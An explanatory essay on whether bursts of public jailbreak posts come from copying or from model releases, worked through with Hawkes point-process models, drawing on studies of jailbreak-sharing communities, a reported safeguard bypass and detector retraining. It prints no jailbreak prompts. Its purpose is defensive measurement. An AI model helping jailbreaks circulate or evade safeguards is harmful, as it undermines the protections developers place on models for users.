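# Do jailbreak posts spread by copying or follow model releases? What self-exciting (Hawkes) models can tell

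## Two explanations for a surge of jailbreak posts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". People who find jailbreaks often publish them on forums, chat servers and social media, and the posts often come in surges.

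A surge of jailbreak posts has two plausible explanations. It may be a chain reaction, in which someone reads a post, tries the prompt, alters it and posts a new version for others to read and alter in turn. Or a company may have launched a new model, and many people may be reacting to the launch without having seen each other's posts. Both can also happen at once. Statisticians study this kind of problem with the Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Alan Hawkes described it in 1971. Seismologists use it for aftershocks, and others have applied it to retweets and Reddit discussion threads. Whether it works for jailbreak posts depends on its assumptions and on the records that exist.

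The event to count is the jailbreak post, a public message that shares a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, whether or not the prompt works. A message that announces a successful jailbreak without sharing the prompt is not counted, although it may well lead other people to post.

### Where people post, and what they may be reacting to

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, chiefly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Reddit hosts topic-based public forums. One of them, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, drew 12,800 members in six months, and it had more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). Discord consists of chat servers that people join through invite links, so outsiders can't see much of what happens there. Prompt-sharing websites catalogue prompts,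 and on one of them, JailbreakChat, visitors voted on whether a prompt worked. Some well-known jailbreakers also post on X.

A release is the launch or update of an AI model on a known date, but other possible causes of jailbreak posts can fall close to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the reported method, and restored access on 1 July. Shortly after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claim, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes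 Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The launch, Pliny's claim, the export controls, the safeguard update and the relaunch all happened within about three weeks, and any of them could have caused a surge of jailbreak posts around that time.

### Event times, rates and the Poisson process

If we record only when each jailbreak post appeared, and ignore its text, author and platform, we get a list of event times $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and so on. The rate, usually written $\lambda$, is the expected number of events per unit of time, for instance two posts a day. It can change over time.

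The simplest model of such a list is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another. Knowing that a post appeared at noon makes another post at one o'clock neither more nor less likely. If the rate is constant, the probability of exactly $k$ posts in a window of length $T$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!}$$

Independent arrivals bunch more than most people expect. At two posts a day, this formula gives a 13.5% chance of a day with none and a 1.7% chance of a day with six or more, so chance alone produces about six such busy days a year. Any other explanation for a surge first requires evidence that chance is unlikely to have produced it.

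Suppose a forum averages two posts a day, or 14 a week. If posts arrived independently at that constant rate, the chance of 60 or more in a week would be below one in a billion billion. A surge that large rules out independent arrivals *at a constant rate*, but it doesn't show that people were copying each other, because the rate may have gone up. The more serious alternative to copying is therefore a Poisson process with a varying rate (called "inhomogeneous" in the technical literature). In this process, posts are still independent of each other, but the rate depends on something external, such as the time of day or the number of days since a launch.

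*Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) fitted a Hawkes process, a constant-rate Poisson process and a varying-rate one to records of people sharing conspiracy theories online. It compared them by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and the Hawkes process scored clearly better than both Poisson processes. But each sequence contained one user's repeat shares of one theory, so the result is about people who keep sharing once they have started and doesn't show that people copy each other. Whether a Hawkes process beats a varying-rate model also depends on which variations in rate that model allows.

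### Outside-driven and copy-driven posts

A post is copy-driven, or endogenous, if an earlier post in the same record caused it. It is outside-driven, or exogenous, if something else caused it, such as a model release or a news story. The label therefore depends on what the record covers. If someone sees a prompt on a private Discord server and puts it on Reddit, the Reddit post is copy-driven in a record that covers both places, but it looks outside-driven in a record of Reddit alone.

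In a Hawkes model, the background rate is the rate at which posts would arrive if no post ever prompted another. *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) includes in this rate both material that appears for the first time and material that users carried over from a community outside the model. A high share of posts attributed to the background rate may therefore mean that people were reacting to a release, but it may equally mean that the copying happened in a community outside the model.

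A count of jailbreak posts alone can't show how many were prompted by earlier posts. Suppose a company launches a model on a Monday, and by Sunday a forum with no other jailbreak traffic has received 60 jailbreak posts. Those posts could come from 60 people who each tried the new model and posted what they found without having seen the others' posts. They could also come from 12 such people, plus 48 follow-ups by people who had read an earlier post.

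| Day | Posts on the forum | If all are separate reactions | If most are follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 21 | 21 reactions | 7 reactions, 14 follow-ups |
| Tuesday | 14 | 14 reactions | 3 reactions, 11 follow-ups |
| Wednesday | 9 | 9 reactions | 1 reaction, 8 follow-ups |
| Thursday | 6 | 6 reactions | 1 reaction, 5 follow-ups |
| Friday | 4 | 4 reactions | 4 follow-ups |
| Saturday | 4 | 4 reactions | 4 follow-ups |
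| Sunday | 2 | 2 reactions | 2 follow-ups |
| Week | 60 | 60 reactions | 12 reactions, 48 follow-ups |

The two histories have identical daily counts. We would expect a burst on launch day and a tail that fades over the week if curiosity about a new product were wearing off, but also if a chain reaction were dying out. In the history with follow-ups, 60 posts directly prompted 48 others, an average of 0.8 each. A Hawkes model estimates this average, which is called the branching ratio.

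In both histories, none of the 60 posts would exist if the company had not launched the model, so "the release caused the surge" is true either way. The histories differ in how many posts the release caused directly and how many came through other posts. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, modeling them as a response partly to newly published software vulnerabilities and partly to earlier attacks. In its results, a spike in the outside component sets off a series of further attacks. Asking whether jailbreak posts spread by copying *or* follow releases is therefore slightly misleading, and the useful quantity is the share of posts due to each.

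The cause of any single post is usually unknown. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019), which studied images that Russian state-sponsored accounts posted on Twitter, states that nobody can know what triggered a given post and that a Hawkes model gives only a probability. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) applied the model to episodes of aggression among young psychiatric inpatients with autism, where the links between episodes are also unobserved. It estimated how likely each episode was to have arisen spontaneously or from an earlier one.

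Jailbreak posts are also hard to classify because one post can be both a copy and a reaction to a release. Shen and colleagues describe a Discord account that shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days in 2023 and quickly moved its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Bard. Such a post reuses old text, but the new model may well have prompted it.

### What hangs on the answer

Suppose moderators of the invented forum delete six of the direct reactions to the launch before anyone reads them. If all 60 posts were separate reactions, the deletions remove only those six, and the other 54 still appear. If 48 of the posts were follow-ups, each of the 12 direct reactions led to four more on average, directly or through other posts, so the deletions also prevent about 24 follow-ups, for a total of about 30 fewer posts. Delaying a post would help in a similar way, by giving the developer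 time to block the prompt before others copy it.

That figure of 30 is a best case, because moderators seldom reach a post before its first readers do, and a would-be copier who misses one post may find the same prompt elsewhere. Platforms have also acted on a much larger scale. X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were already filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. A ban like Reddit's may break chains of copying, or it may move them to places where outsiders cannot count them.

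If most posts are separate reactions to releases, defenders gain more by concentrating effort around launch dates, with testing beforehand, extra staff in the launch week, and quick repairs. Anthropic did some of this in the month before Fable 5 came out, when it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It also said it was creating a team to watch key jailbreak submission channels around the clock, which makes sense under either explanation.

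The answer would also affect how often developers should update their jailbreak detectors. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining weekly kept that share low. Developers could time much of the retraining to model releases if new jailbreaks arrive mostly then, but a weekly schedule looks better if jailbreaks keep spreading and mutating between releases.

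The cyberattack model is the closest precedent for using an estimate this way. One of its stated purposes is choosing a response based on whether the threat comes from new vulnerabilities or earlier attacks.

However, the split matters less for harm from cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a scale for their severity, and one of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score on that criterion, so the 48 follow-ups to the first public post add nothing to it. They may still matter, because they put the prompt in front of more people and produce variants that a filter may not recognise.

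### No direct study so far

Nobody appears to have fitted a Hawkes process to jailbreak posts. Three queries on the preprint server arXiv and one on the wider web, in early December 2026, turned up no such study, though a search this small could have missed a paper that describes the same work in other words. The closest match among the results was by Shen and colleagues, who tracked groups of similar prompts across platforms. The earliest large group first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and Discord servers about a month later. This sequence suggests copying, but it does not show what share of posts copying produced.

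Missing dates probably explain part of the gap. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared several collections of chatbot prompts and conversations and found that two had no dates, and that in others the dates were too close together to show change over time. Piet and colleagues also complain that most datasets for testing jailbreak detectors lack timestamps. In their own benchmark, they assume that users who discover a jailbreak spread it on social platforms, and that people look for new jailbreaks as developers improve their models' safeguards. Both assumptions are reasonable for testing detectors, but Piet and colleagues don't estimate how many posts each one accounts for.

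## How a Hawkes process represents copying

In a Hawkes process, copying and outside causes both add to the rate of posting. *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes* (Hawkes, 1971) suggested epidemics as one use of the model, because each case of a disease makes further cases more likely.

### The formula

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, write the rate at time $t$ as

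$$\lambda(t) = \mu(t) + n \sum_{t_i < t} h(t - t_i)$$

The first term, $\mu(t)$, is the background rate. Hawkes kept it constant, but it has to vary over time in a model of release effects.

The sum covers every post before time $t$, and each one adds to the current rate. How much it adds depends on the branching ratio $n$, the average number of further posts that one post directly prompts, and on the response kernel $h$, which spreads those follow-ups over the time after the post. The area under $h$ is 1, so $h$ affects only the timing of follow-ups and not their average number. The rate jumps whenever a post appears and then falls back towards the background rate.

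The usual kernel is exponential:

$$h(u) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, e^{-u/\tau}$$

Here $u$ is the time since the earlier post and $\tau$ is the average delay before a follow-up. If $\tau$ is one day, half of a post's direct follow-ups arrive within about 17 hours and 95% within three days. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this exponential kernel as by far the most common choice, largely because it makes the mathematics and computing easy. Seismologists prefer a power-law kernel, which falls off much more slowly, because aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for more than ten years.

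Neither shape is obviously right for jailbreak posts. Someone who copies a prompt may first read it, try it and rewrite it, so follow-ups might peak hours after the original. A gamma-shaped kernel allows for this delay. Old prompts can also return months later, when someone tries them on a new model. A kernel that fades within days would force the fit to count those late copies as background.

### The same process as a family tree

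Hawkes and Oakes showed in *A cluster process representation of a self-exciting process* (1974) that the process can be described equivalently as a set of family trees. Background posts arrive on their own, as a Poisson process with rate $\mu$. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) calls these background events "immigrants". Each one has a Poisson-distributed number of direct offspring, with mean $n$, and the kernel determines their delays. Those offspring have offspring by the same rule, and so on. A background post and all its descendants form a cluster. The times of all the posts, without the family links, form a Hawkes process with exactly the rate given above.

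This picture makes it easy to work out how large a chain of copying gets. One background post has $n$ children on average. Each child has $n$ children of its own, which makes $n^2$ grandchildren, then $n^3$ great-grandchildren. If $n$ is below 1, the generations shrink and their sum is finite:

$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

The average cluster has about 1.4 posts when $n = 0.3$ and 5 when $n = 0.8$. In the invented forum above, 12 direct reactions to a launch grew into 60 posts, an average of 5 per cluster. The average rises steeply as $n$ approaches 1, reaching 10 posts at $n = 0.9$ and 20 at $n = 0.95$, so a small error in $n$ in that range leads to a large error in the estimated cluster size.

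At exactly $n = 1$, every cluster still dies out eventually, but the sizes vary so much that their average is infinite. Above 1, a cluster has some chance of growing forever, but it may still die out. With $n = 1.2$ and Poisson-distributed offspring, about 69% of clusters do. A forum has a limited number of readers, so a value above 1 can only describe the early part of a surge.

The formula also assumes that the tenth copy of a prompt attracts as many follow-ups as the first, which seems unlikely once most readers have seen it. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) describes an epidemic model in which each case instead causes fewer new ones when the disease is already common.

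### When n is also the share of copies

The branching ratio is the average number of follow-ups per post, but people often read it as the share of posts that are follow-ups. The two are easiest to compare where the links between posts are known. *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards* (Meagher and Friel, 2025) covers six weeks of r/ireland, a Reddit forum where each comment is stored with a record of what it replies to. Of 117,787 posts and comments, 38,616 opened a discussion and 79,171 were replies. That is 0.67 replies per item, which is also the share of items that were replies, because every reply has exactly one parent.

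In a Hawkes process with a constant background and $n$ below 1, the same agreement holds for the long-run rates. Call the long-run rate of posting $R$. It consists of background posts, at rate $\mu$, and follow-ups, at rate $nR$, so

$$R = \mu + nR, \qquad R = \frac{\mu}{1-n}$$

and the share of follow-ups is $nR/R = n$. Filimonov and Sornette state the equality for this case. If $n$ is 1 or more, the rate never settles, and a share above 100% would make no sense anyway.

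If the background varies, the share of follow-ups changes from day to day even though $n$ stays the same. In the invented launch week, 14 of Monday's 21 posts (67%) were follow-ups, and from Friday onwards all posts were. The share for the whole week equals the branching ratio of 0.8, or 80%, only because every chain had ended by Sunday. Stopping the recording on Monday night would have given a smaller share. Jailbreak posts may well follow releases, so it is safer to report the estimated number of copy-driven posts in a stated period than to use $n$ as the share.

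### Four posts worked by hand

Suppose a forum has a constant background rate of 0.4 jailbreak posts a day, a branching ratio of 0.8 and an exponential kernel with an average delay of one day. It averages $0.4/(1-0.8) = 2$ posts a day in the long run. Four posts appear, at noon on Monday, noon on Tuesday, midnight at the end of Tuesday, and noon on Wednesday. We want to know whether an earlier post prompted the fourth.

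The first three posts are 2, 1 and 0.5 days old when the fourth appears. The rate just before it is

$$\lambda = 0.4 + 0.8\,(e^{-2} + e^{-1} + e^{-0.5}) \approx 1.29 \text{ posts a day}$$

The background and each earlier post act as separate sources of new posts. The probability that the fourth post came from a particular source is that source's share of the total rate at that moment. In Reinhart's general rule, the probability for post $i$ is $\mu(t_i)/\lambda(t_i)$ for the background and $n\,h(t_i - t_j)/\lambda(t_i)$ for an earlier post $j$.

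| Possible source of the fourth post | Contribution to the rate (posts a day) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.40 | 31% |
| Monday noon | 0.11 | 8% |
| Tuesday noon | 0.29 | 23% |
| Tuesday midnight | 0.49 | 38% |
| Total | 1.29 | 100% |

The most likely single source of the fourth post is the most recent post before it, at 38%, and the chance that one of the earlier posts prompted it is 69%. These figures depend heavily on the background rate. If a model launch had raised that rate to 2 posts a day by Wednesday noon, the same four posting times would give a 69% chance that the fourth post was background.

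Because single attributions are this uncertain, seismologists use a procedure, described by Reinhart, that draws each earthquake's parent at random according to these probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Drawing a parent for every event produces a complete family tree. Repeating the draw produces many different trees, and features that recur in nearly all of them are more trustworthy than any single link. The same procedure could give a fairly stable count of copy-driven posts even when nobody can tell which post copied which. But if the background or kernel is wrong, every tree will share the error.

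### Fitting the model

The values of $\mu$, $n$ and $\tau$ have to be estimated. One way would be to measure how strongly posts bunch together at different time lags and pick values that reproduce the bunching. But Hawkes found in 1971 that a process whose rate varies randomly for outside reasons can have exactly the same covariance between different times as a self-exciting one, so no method that relies only on such summaries can tell the two apart.

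The standard method, maximum likelihood, uses the whole sequence of times. It chooses the values under which the observed sequence is most probable. For $N$ posts in a record of length $T$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\log L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \lambda(t_i) - \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt$$

The first part is larger when the model's rate is high at the times posts appeared. The second part is the expected total number of posts over the record under the model, and subtracting it keeps the fitted rate from being raised everywhere.

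If the record of the same four posts runs from the start of Monday to the end of Wednesday, with no earlier posts, the values used above give a log-likelihood of −4.34. A constant rate of one and a third posts a day, with no copying, gives −2.85, so the observed posting times are about 4.5 times as probable under the constant rate.

The expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Reinhart recommends for its numerical stability, uses the attribution probabilities to find the best parameter values. It starts with guessed values and calculates the chance that each post was background. In the example, these chances add up to 2.26 background posts, which leaves 1.74 follow-ups. Dividing 2.26 by the three days gives a new background rate of 0.75 a day. To update $n$, the algorithm divides the follow-ups by the number of posts, but counts each post only for the part of its response period that lies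 inside the record. The four posts therefore count as 2.72, and the new $n$ is 1.74/2.72, or 0.64. The algorithm then recalculates the probabilities with the new values and repeats these steps until the values stop changing.

With the average delay fixed at one day, the algorithm ends at $n = 0$. Four posts are far too few to estimate $n$ reliably, and these happen to be spread quite evenly. But the result shows how much the 69% chance of copying depended on the assumption that $n$ was 0.8.

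Longer records have other problems. The likelihood can be almost flat over a wide range of values, so different combinations of background and copying fit nearly equally well, and some numerical searches never converge. Filimonov and Sornette also found that the likelihood can have several peaks, so a search can stop at the wrong one. If the record starts in the middle of a chain, the fit counts follow-ups to unseen earlier posts as background, which makes the estimate of $n$ too low, though other faults can make it too high.

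### Checking the fit

Maximum likelihood always returns the best Hawkes process for a record, even if no Hawkes process describes the record well. The usual check replaces clock time with the number of posts the fitted model expected up to that point:

$$\xi_i = \int_0^{t_i} \lambda(t)\,dt$$

This stretches the busy periods and compresses the quiet ones. If the model is right, the rescaled times $\xi_i$ look like a Poisson process with rate 1, so the gaps between them are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. With the values first assumed for the forum, the four posts fall at 0.20, 1.11, 1.74 and 2.51 on the new scale. In a long record, any bunching that remains on this scale is a sign that the model is missing something.

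*Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (2026) applies the check to shootings in which the perpetrator died at the scene. The model passed when fitted separately to the years before and after 2000, but failed when fitted to the whole period from 1966 to 2024, which suggests that the underlying process had changed. A multi-year record of jailbreak posts could easily fail in the same way, since models, safeguards and forums have changed a great deal since 2023.

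Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weaker evidence for a model than it looks, because analysts normally fit the model and test it on the same data, and the fitted parameter values suit those data better than the true values would. Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, simulated events from a Hawkes process and tested whether the model fit. A test at the 5% level should have rejected the model in about 25 of 500 runs, but a test that ignored the fitting step rejected it at most once.

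Such a lenient test can also fail to reject a wrong model. Baars and colleagues simulated events driven only by an outside influence, at a rate that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and tested whether a Hawkes process fitted them. With roughly 6,000 events in each run, one common version of the uncorrected test rejected the Hawkes process in 170 of 500 runs, and their corrected test rejected it in 242. With ten times as many events, both tests rejected it every time. A jailbreak record with a few hundred or a few thousand posts could therefore pass the test even if nobody had copied anyone.

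The corrected test does not cover Hawkes processes whose background rate varies over time. Anyone who includes model releases in the background would therefore have to calibrate the check another way, for instance by simulating many records from the fitted model and refitting the model to each one.

### Why an average says little about a famous post

Suppose a forum has 1,000 jailbreak posts, 200 of which directly copy the prompt in one famous post, and no other post has any follow-ups. The branching ratio is 0.2 follow-ups per post, which is a correct average but doesn't describe the famous post or any of the others.

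Even if all posts were equally likely to be copied, chance alone would produce large differences in cluster size. *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) treats the size of a Hawkes cluster as the total number of individuals in a branching process with Poisson-distributed offspring, which gives the distribution of sizes as well as the mean. With $n = 0.8$, 45% of background posts have no follow-ups, and the median cluster has two posts. About one cluster in nine has more than ten posts, and these large clusters largely account for the mean of five.

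*A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) describes the branching ratio $n$ both as the expected proportion of offspring in a cluster and as the probability that an event came from self-excitation. Only the second description is accurate. In a long record with $n = 0.8$, a randomly chosen post has an 80% probability of being a follow-up, but follow-ups make up on average only 40% of the posts in a randomly chosen chain, because so many chains consist of a single post.

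Real posts differ in their appeal, which adds to the variation in how many replies they get. In their model of r/ireland, Meagher and Friel let each post and comment have its own expected number of replies, drawn from a gamma distribution. The average was about 0.65 for both posts and comments. They estimate that the most reply-prone fifth of posts drew 47–53% of the expected replies to posts, and that 58–62% of posts got none. If all posts had the same expected number of replies, with the same average, about 52% would get none. Comments varied less, with the top fifth drawing 29–34% of the replies to comments. Even this model produced too few discussions with more than about thirty entries.

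Those numbers concern replies to ordinary posts on a national forum, and copying a jailbreak takes more effort than replying to a comment. Still, jailbreak prompts probably differ in appeal at least as much, since some work and others don't. If they vary as much as the posts on r/ireland, deleting a few at random would usually prevent few copies, though deleting the right one could prevent a large share of them.

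Meagher and Friel compared five versions of their model. Before a discussion began, none of them predicted its size better than the general distribution of past sizes did. After two to four hours of observation, all five predicted it fairly well. The simplest version, in which every post had the same expected number of replies, did as well as the most elaborate one. A moderator might therefore learn more from the first few hours of responses to a jailbreak post than from any estimate of $n$.

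### Two meanings of "prompted"

Saying that a post prompts later posts can mean that knowing about it improves the forecast of what comes next, or that the later posts would not have appeared without it. Copy-driven posts, as defined earlier, are prompted in the second, causal sense. A Hawkes model fitted to posting times directly supports only the claim about forecasting.

Statisticians say that one series of events Granger-causes another if the first series' past helps to forecast the second. *Hawkes Processes with Delayed Granger Causality* (2023) relies on a theorem that events of one type Granger-cause events of another exactly when the kernel linking them is not zero everywhere. In a correctly specified model, a positive $n$ therefore shows that earlier posts help to forecast later ones. This may be because people copy the earlier posts, or because those posts are early signs of something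 else.

Criminologists say that a burglary may *boost* the risk of another nearby, for example because the burglar comes back, or merely *flag* a neighbourhood that was attractive to burglars all along. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) fitted a self-exciting model to 2,892 burglaries in Pittsburgh. They reported that each burglary "stimulates or predicts" 0.59 further ones on average, wording that allows for both explanations. This estimate was lower than the one they got with less information about the neighbourhoods, as we would expect if part of the apparent boosting had been flagging.

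Similarly, the first jailbreak post after a launch can predict later posts without causing them. An observer who sees it can infer that a new model is out and that people are trying to break it, so more posts are likely, even if none of those people ever see the first one. In that case, deleting the first post would not prevent any others. The earlier calculation, in which removing six posts also prevented about 24 follow-ups, is valid only if earlier posts cause later ones.

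It is also hard to tell whether a single post caused a copy. A post can be the source of a copy that would have appeared anyway, because the copier would have found the same prompt elsewhere. Text similarity and reply links can help identify the source, but they can't show whether the copy would have appeared without it.

*Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (2021) uses a model to simulate how a past sequence of events would have differed under changed settings. In one experiment with simulated data, some of the original sequences had at most nine events each. With self-excitation 44% stronger, some alternative versions had more than 200 events, because each additional event could trigger others. For jailbreak posts, a similar exercise could estimate how many copies a faster takedown would have prevented, but the estimate would depend on the assumption that the kernel represents real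 copying.

That assumption is most doubtful when the data leave out an important process that drives the events. *Causal screening for dynamical systems* (2019) warns that causal conclusions from Hawkes models can then be false. For jailbreak posts, the missing processes could include private Discord chats, news coverage and safeguard updates. Model releases are the easiest outside cause to add because they usually have a public date, while many of these other events do not.

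## How a release enters the model

A release has a public date, so we can include it directly in the Hawkes formula, but it is harder to decide which term it should change. A new model could easily raise both the background rate and the branching ratio $n$. It may raise the background rate by bringing in people who would not otherwise have posted, and it may raise $n$ by giving people more reason to copy old prompts, since they want to know whether those prompts still work.

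### A pulse, a higher n, or both

The simplest version adds a temporary pulse to the background:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu_0 + a\,g(t-T) + n\sum_{t_i<t} h(t-t_i)$$

Here $T$ is the release date, $\mu_0$ is the ordinary background rate, and $a$ is the average number of posts that the release prompts directly. The curve $g$ spreads those posts over the days after the release, so it is zero before the release and has an area of 1. Each further release gets its own pulse.

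We have to guess the shape of $g$ unless we can measure outside interest. Rizoiu, Xie and colleagues measured it for YouTube videos in *Expecting to be HIP* (2016). They replaced the background with $\mu s(t)$, where $s(t)$ is the daily number of shares of a video, or of tweets linking to it, and $\mu$ is the number of views each share or tweet brings directly. They fitted the model to the first 90 days of each video's history and forecast the next 30. Over more than 13,000 videos, the average error was 28.6% lower than that of the best methods based on past popularity alone.

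For jailbreak posts, $s(t)$ might be the daily number of news stories about a new model. But an input measured on another site is not always an outside cause. YouTube counts shares made with a button under the video, so people have usually opened a video before they share it. Similarly, some news stories about a model cover its jailbreaks and may be responses to the posts.

The second version leaves the background alone and raises $n$:

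$$\lambda(t) = \mu_0 + \big[n_0 + b\,k(t-T)\big]\sum_{t_i<t} h(t-t_i)$$

The curve $k$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the release and then fades, so the branching ratio rises from $n_0$ to $n_0+b$ and later returns to its old value. The bracket depends on the current date, not the date of the earlier post, so a release can lead people to copy older prompts again. *TiDeH* (2016), a model of retweets, similarly multiplies the influence of all earlier retweets by one factor that changes over time. In its data that factor eventually fell to zero, whereas a release would raise it.

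This works only if the kernel decays slowly. With an exponential kernel and an average delay of one day, a 90-day-old prompt has practically no influence left to multiply.

The two versions usually produce surges of different shapes. A background pulse can have its largest effect on the first day, while a rise in $n$ usually takes longer to build because the extra copies depend on earlier ones. The earlier forum, with a background of 0.4 posts a day, $n = 0.8$ and an average delay of one day, normally gets 14 posts a week. If a launch raises $n$ to 1.2 for a week, the expected total for that week is about 59, with the rate climbing from 2.8 posts a day to about 17. However, a very sharp rise in $n$ can also produce an early peak. If $n$ jumps to 3 for one day and then returns to 0.8, the forum can expect about 21 posts on the first day and 12 on the second, much like the fall from 21 to 14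 in the invented launch week.

The third version contains both effects:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu_0 + a\,g(t-T) + \big[n_0 + b\,k(t-T)\big]\sum_{t_i<t} h(t-t_i)$$

It is probably the most realistic of the three and the hardest to fit, because it has the most unknowns and there is only one surge per release to estimate them from.

### Root cause and immediate cause

Suppose a release directly prompts 20 posts on an otherwise silent forum and leaves $n$ unchanged. The cluster-size formula then gives a total of about 100 posts if $n = 0.8$ and about 29 if $n = 0.3$, including the original 20.

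| Branching ratio | Posts prompted directly by the release | Copies | Total | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 9 | 29 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |

In the family-tree picture, every chain starts with one of the 20 direct posts, so the release is the root cause of all 100 posts in the last row. It is the immediate cause of only those 20, and each of the other 80 has an earlier post as its immediate cause.

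Shares become less meaningful if the release also raises $n$. Suppose $n$ would have been 0.3 without the release, and the release raises it to 0.8 until all the chains have ended. The direct posts alone would have led to 29 posts, and the higher $n$ alone to none, because there would have been no posts to copy. Together they lead to 100, so 71 posts depend on both effects, and any rule for dividing those 71 between the two would be arbitrary. Reporting the expected total with each effect switched off in turn is clearer.

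### Burst shapes on YouTube

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system*, tried to infer the cause of a burst from its shape. They collected daily view counts for nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos either had little activity or had views that a statistical test could not distinguish from random arrivals. Copying may still have driven some of those views, since short chains can be too small to detect. The other 10%, about 500,000 videos, had clear bursts.

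Their model is a Hawkes process in which one person's viewing leads others to watch. Its kernel falls off as the power law $1/t^{1+\theta}$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. After the peak, daily views should fall roughly as $1/t^p$, where the exponent $p$ depends on how the burst began and how close $n$ is to 1. When $n$ is well below 1, chains end quickly and the decline follows the kernel. When $n$ is close to 1, views prompted by earlier views keep arriving and the decline is slower, and it is slowest if the burst itself grew out of copying.

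| Type of burst | Share of views on the peak day | Predicted $p$ | Most common $p$ found | Views on day 10 as a share of day 1 | Growth before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little copying | 80–100% | $1+\theta$ | 1.4 | 4% | Very little |
| Outside shock, $n$ near 1 | 20–80% | $1-\theta$ | 0.6 | 25% | Very little |
| Copy-driven, $n$ near 1 | 0–20% | $1-2\theta$ | 0.2 | 63% | Substantial |

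Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views on the peak day and then measured the exponents. A single value, $\theta = 0.4$, reproduces all three exponents, which is good evidence that the model describes something real about these bursts. The sorting accounts for part of the result, because a video that declines slowly will have a smaller share of its views on the peak day, but it doesn't determine the three values. The growth before the peak is a more independent check, because they measured the exponents only from views after the peak.

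They did not observe who told whom about a video, so they inferred word of mouth from the curves. The same inference can be wrong for jailbreak posts. In the invented launch week, 21 of the 60 posts appeared on Monday, a peak share of 35%. That share would put the week in the middle row, an outside shock followed by a lot of copying, even if all 60 posts were separate reactions.

### Films and other events that people expect

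In the same paper, Crane and Sornette introduced the two kinds of burst by comparing Google searches for "tsunami" after the Asian disaster of December 2004 with searches for "Harry Potter movie" around the release of one of the films. The tsunami searches jumped suddenly. The film searches grew before the release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards, which they described as the signature of word of mouth. This is the most awkward case for the method, because the burst attributed to word of mouth occurred around a release.

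But the studio had announced the release date, so millions of people could have become more interested as it approached without influencing one another. The formula can represent this simply by starting the pulse $g$ before $T$.

*Modeling Collective Anticipation and Response on Wikipedia* (Kobayashi, Gildersleve and colleagues, 2021) fitted a pulse of this kind to page views around 842 planned events, including 229 film releases. The curve rises exponentially before the peak, falls exponentially afterwards and also follows a daily cycle. For a typical film, the time constant was 34 hours for the rise and 87 hours for the fall, so interest built over days and faded over about a week. Across the events, the curve accounted for a median of 88% of the variation in page views, compared with 74% for the symmetric power law that Crane and Sornette associate with copying. The better fit may be partly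 due to the curve having eight adjustable parameters instead of four.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the early growth to independent individuals. One of their reasons is that the growth takes more than ten hours, longer than information usually takes to spread online. It was that slow for films, but the typical time constant was about six hours for elections and about one hour for football matches. Their other reason is that Wikipedia shows people much less of what others are looking at than a social network does. This makes copying within Wikipedia unlikely, but readers may still have looked up a film because a friend mentioned it somewhere else. The fit therefore shows that growth before a scheduled date doesn't require copying, but it doesn't rule out copying for the films.

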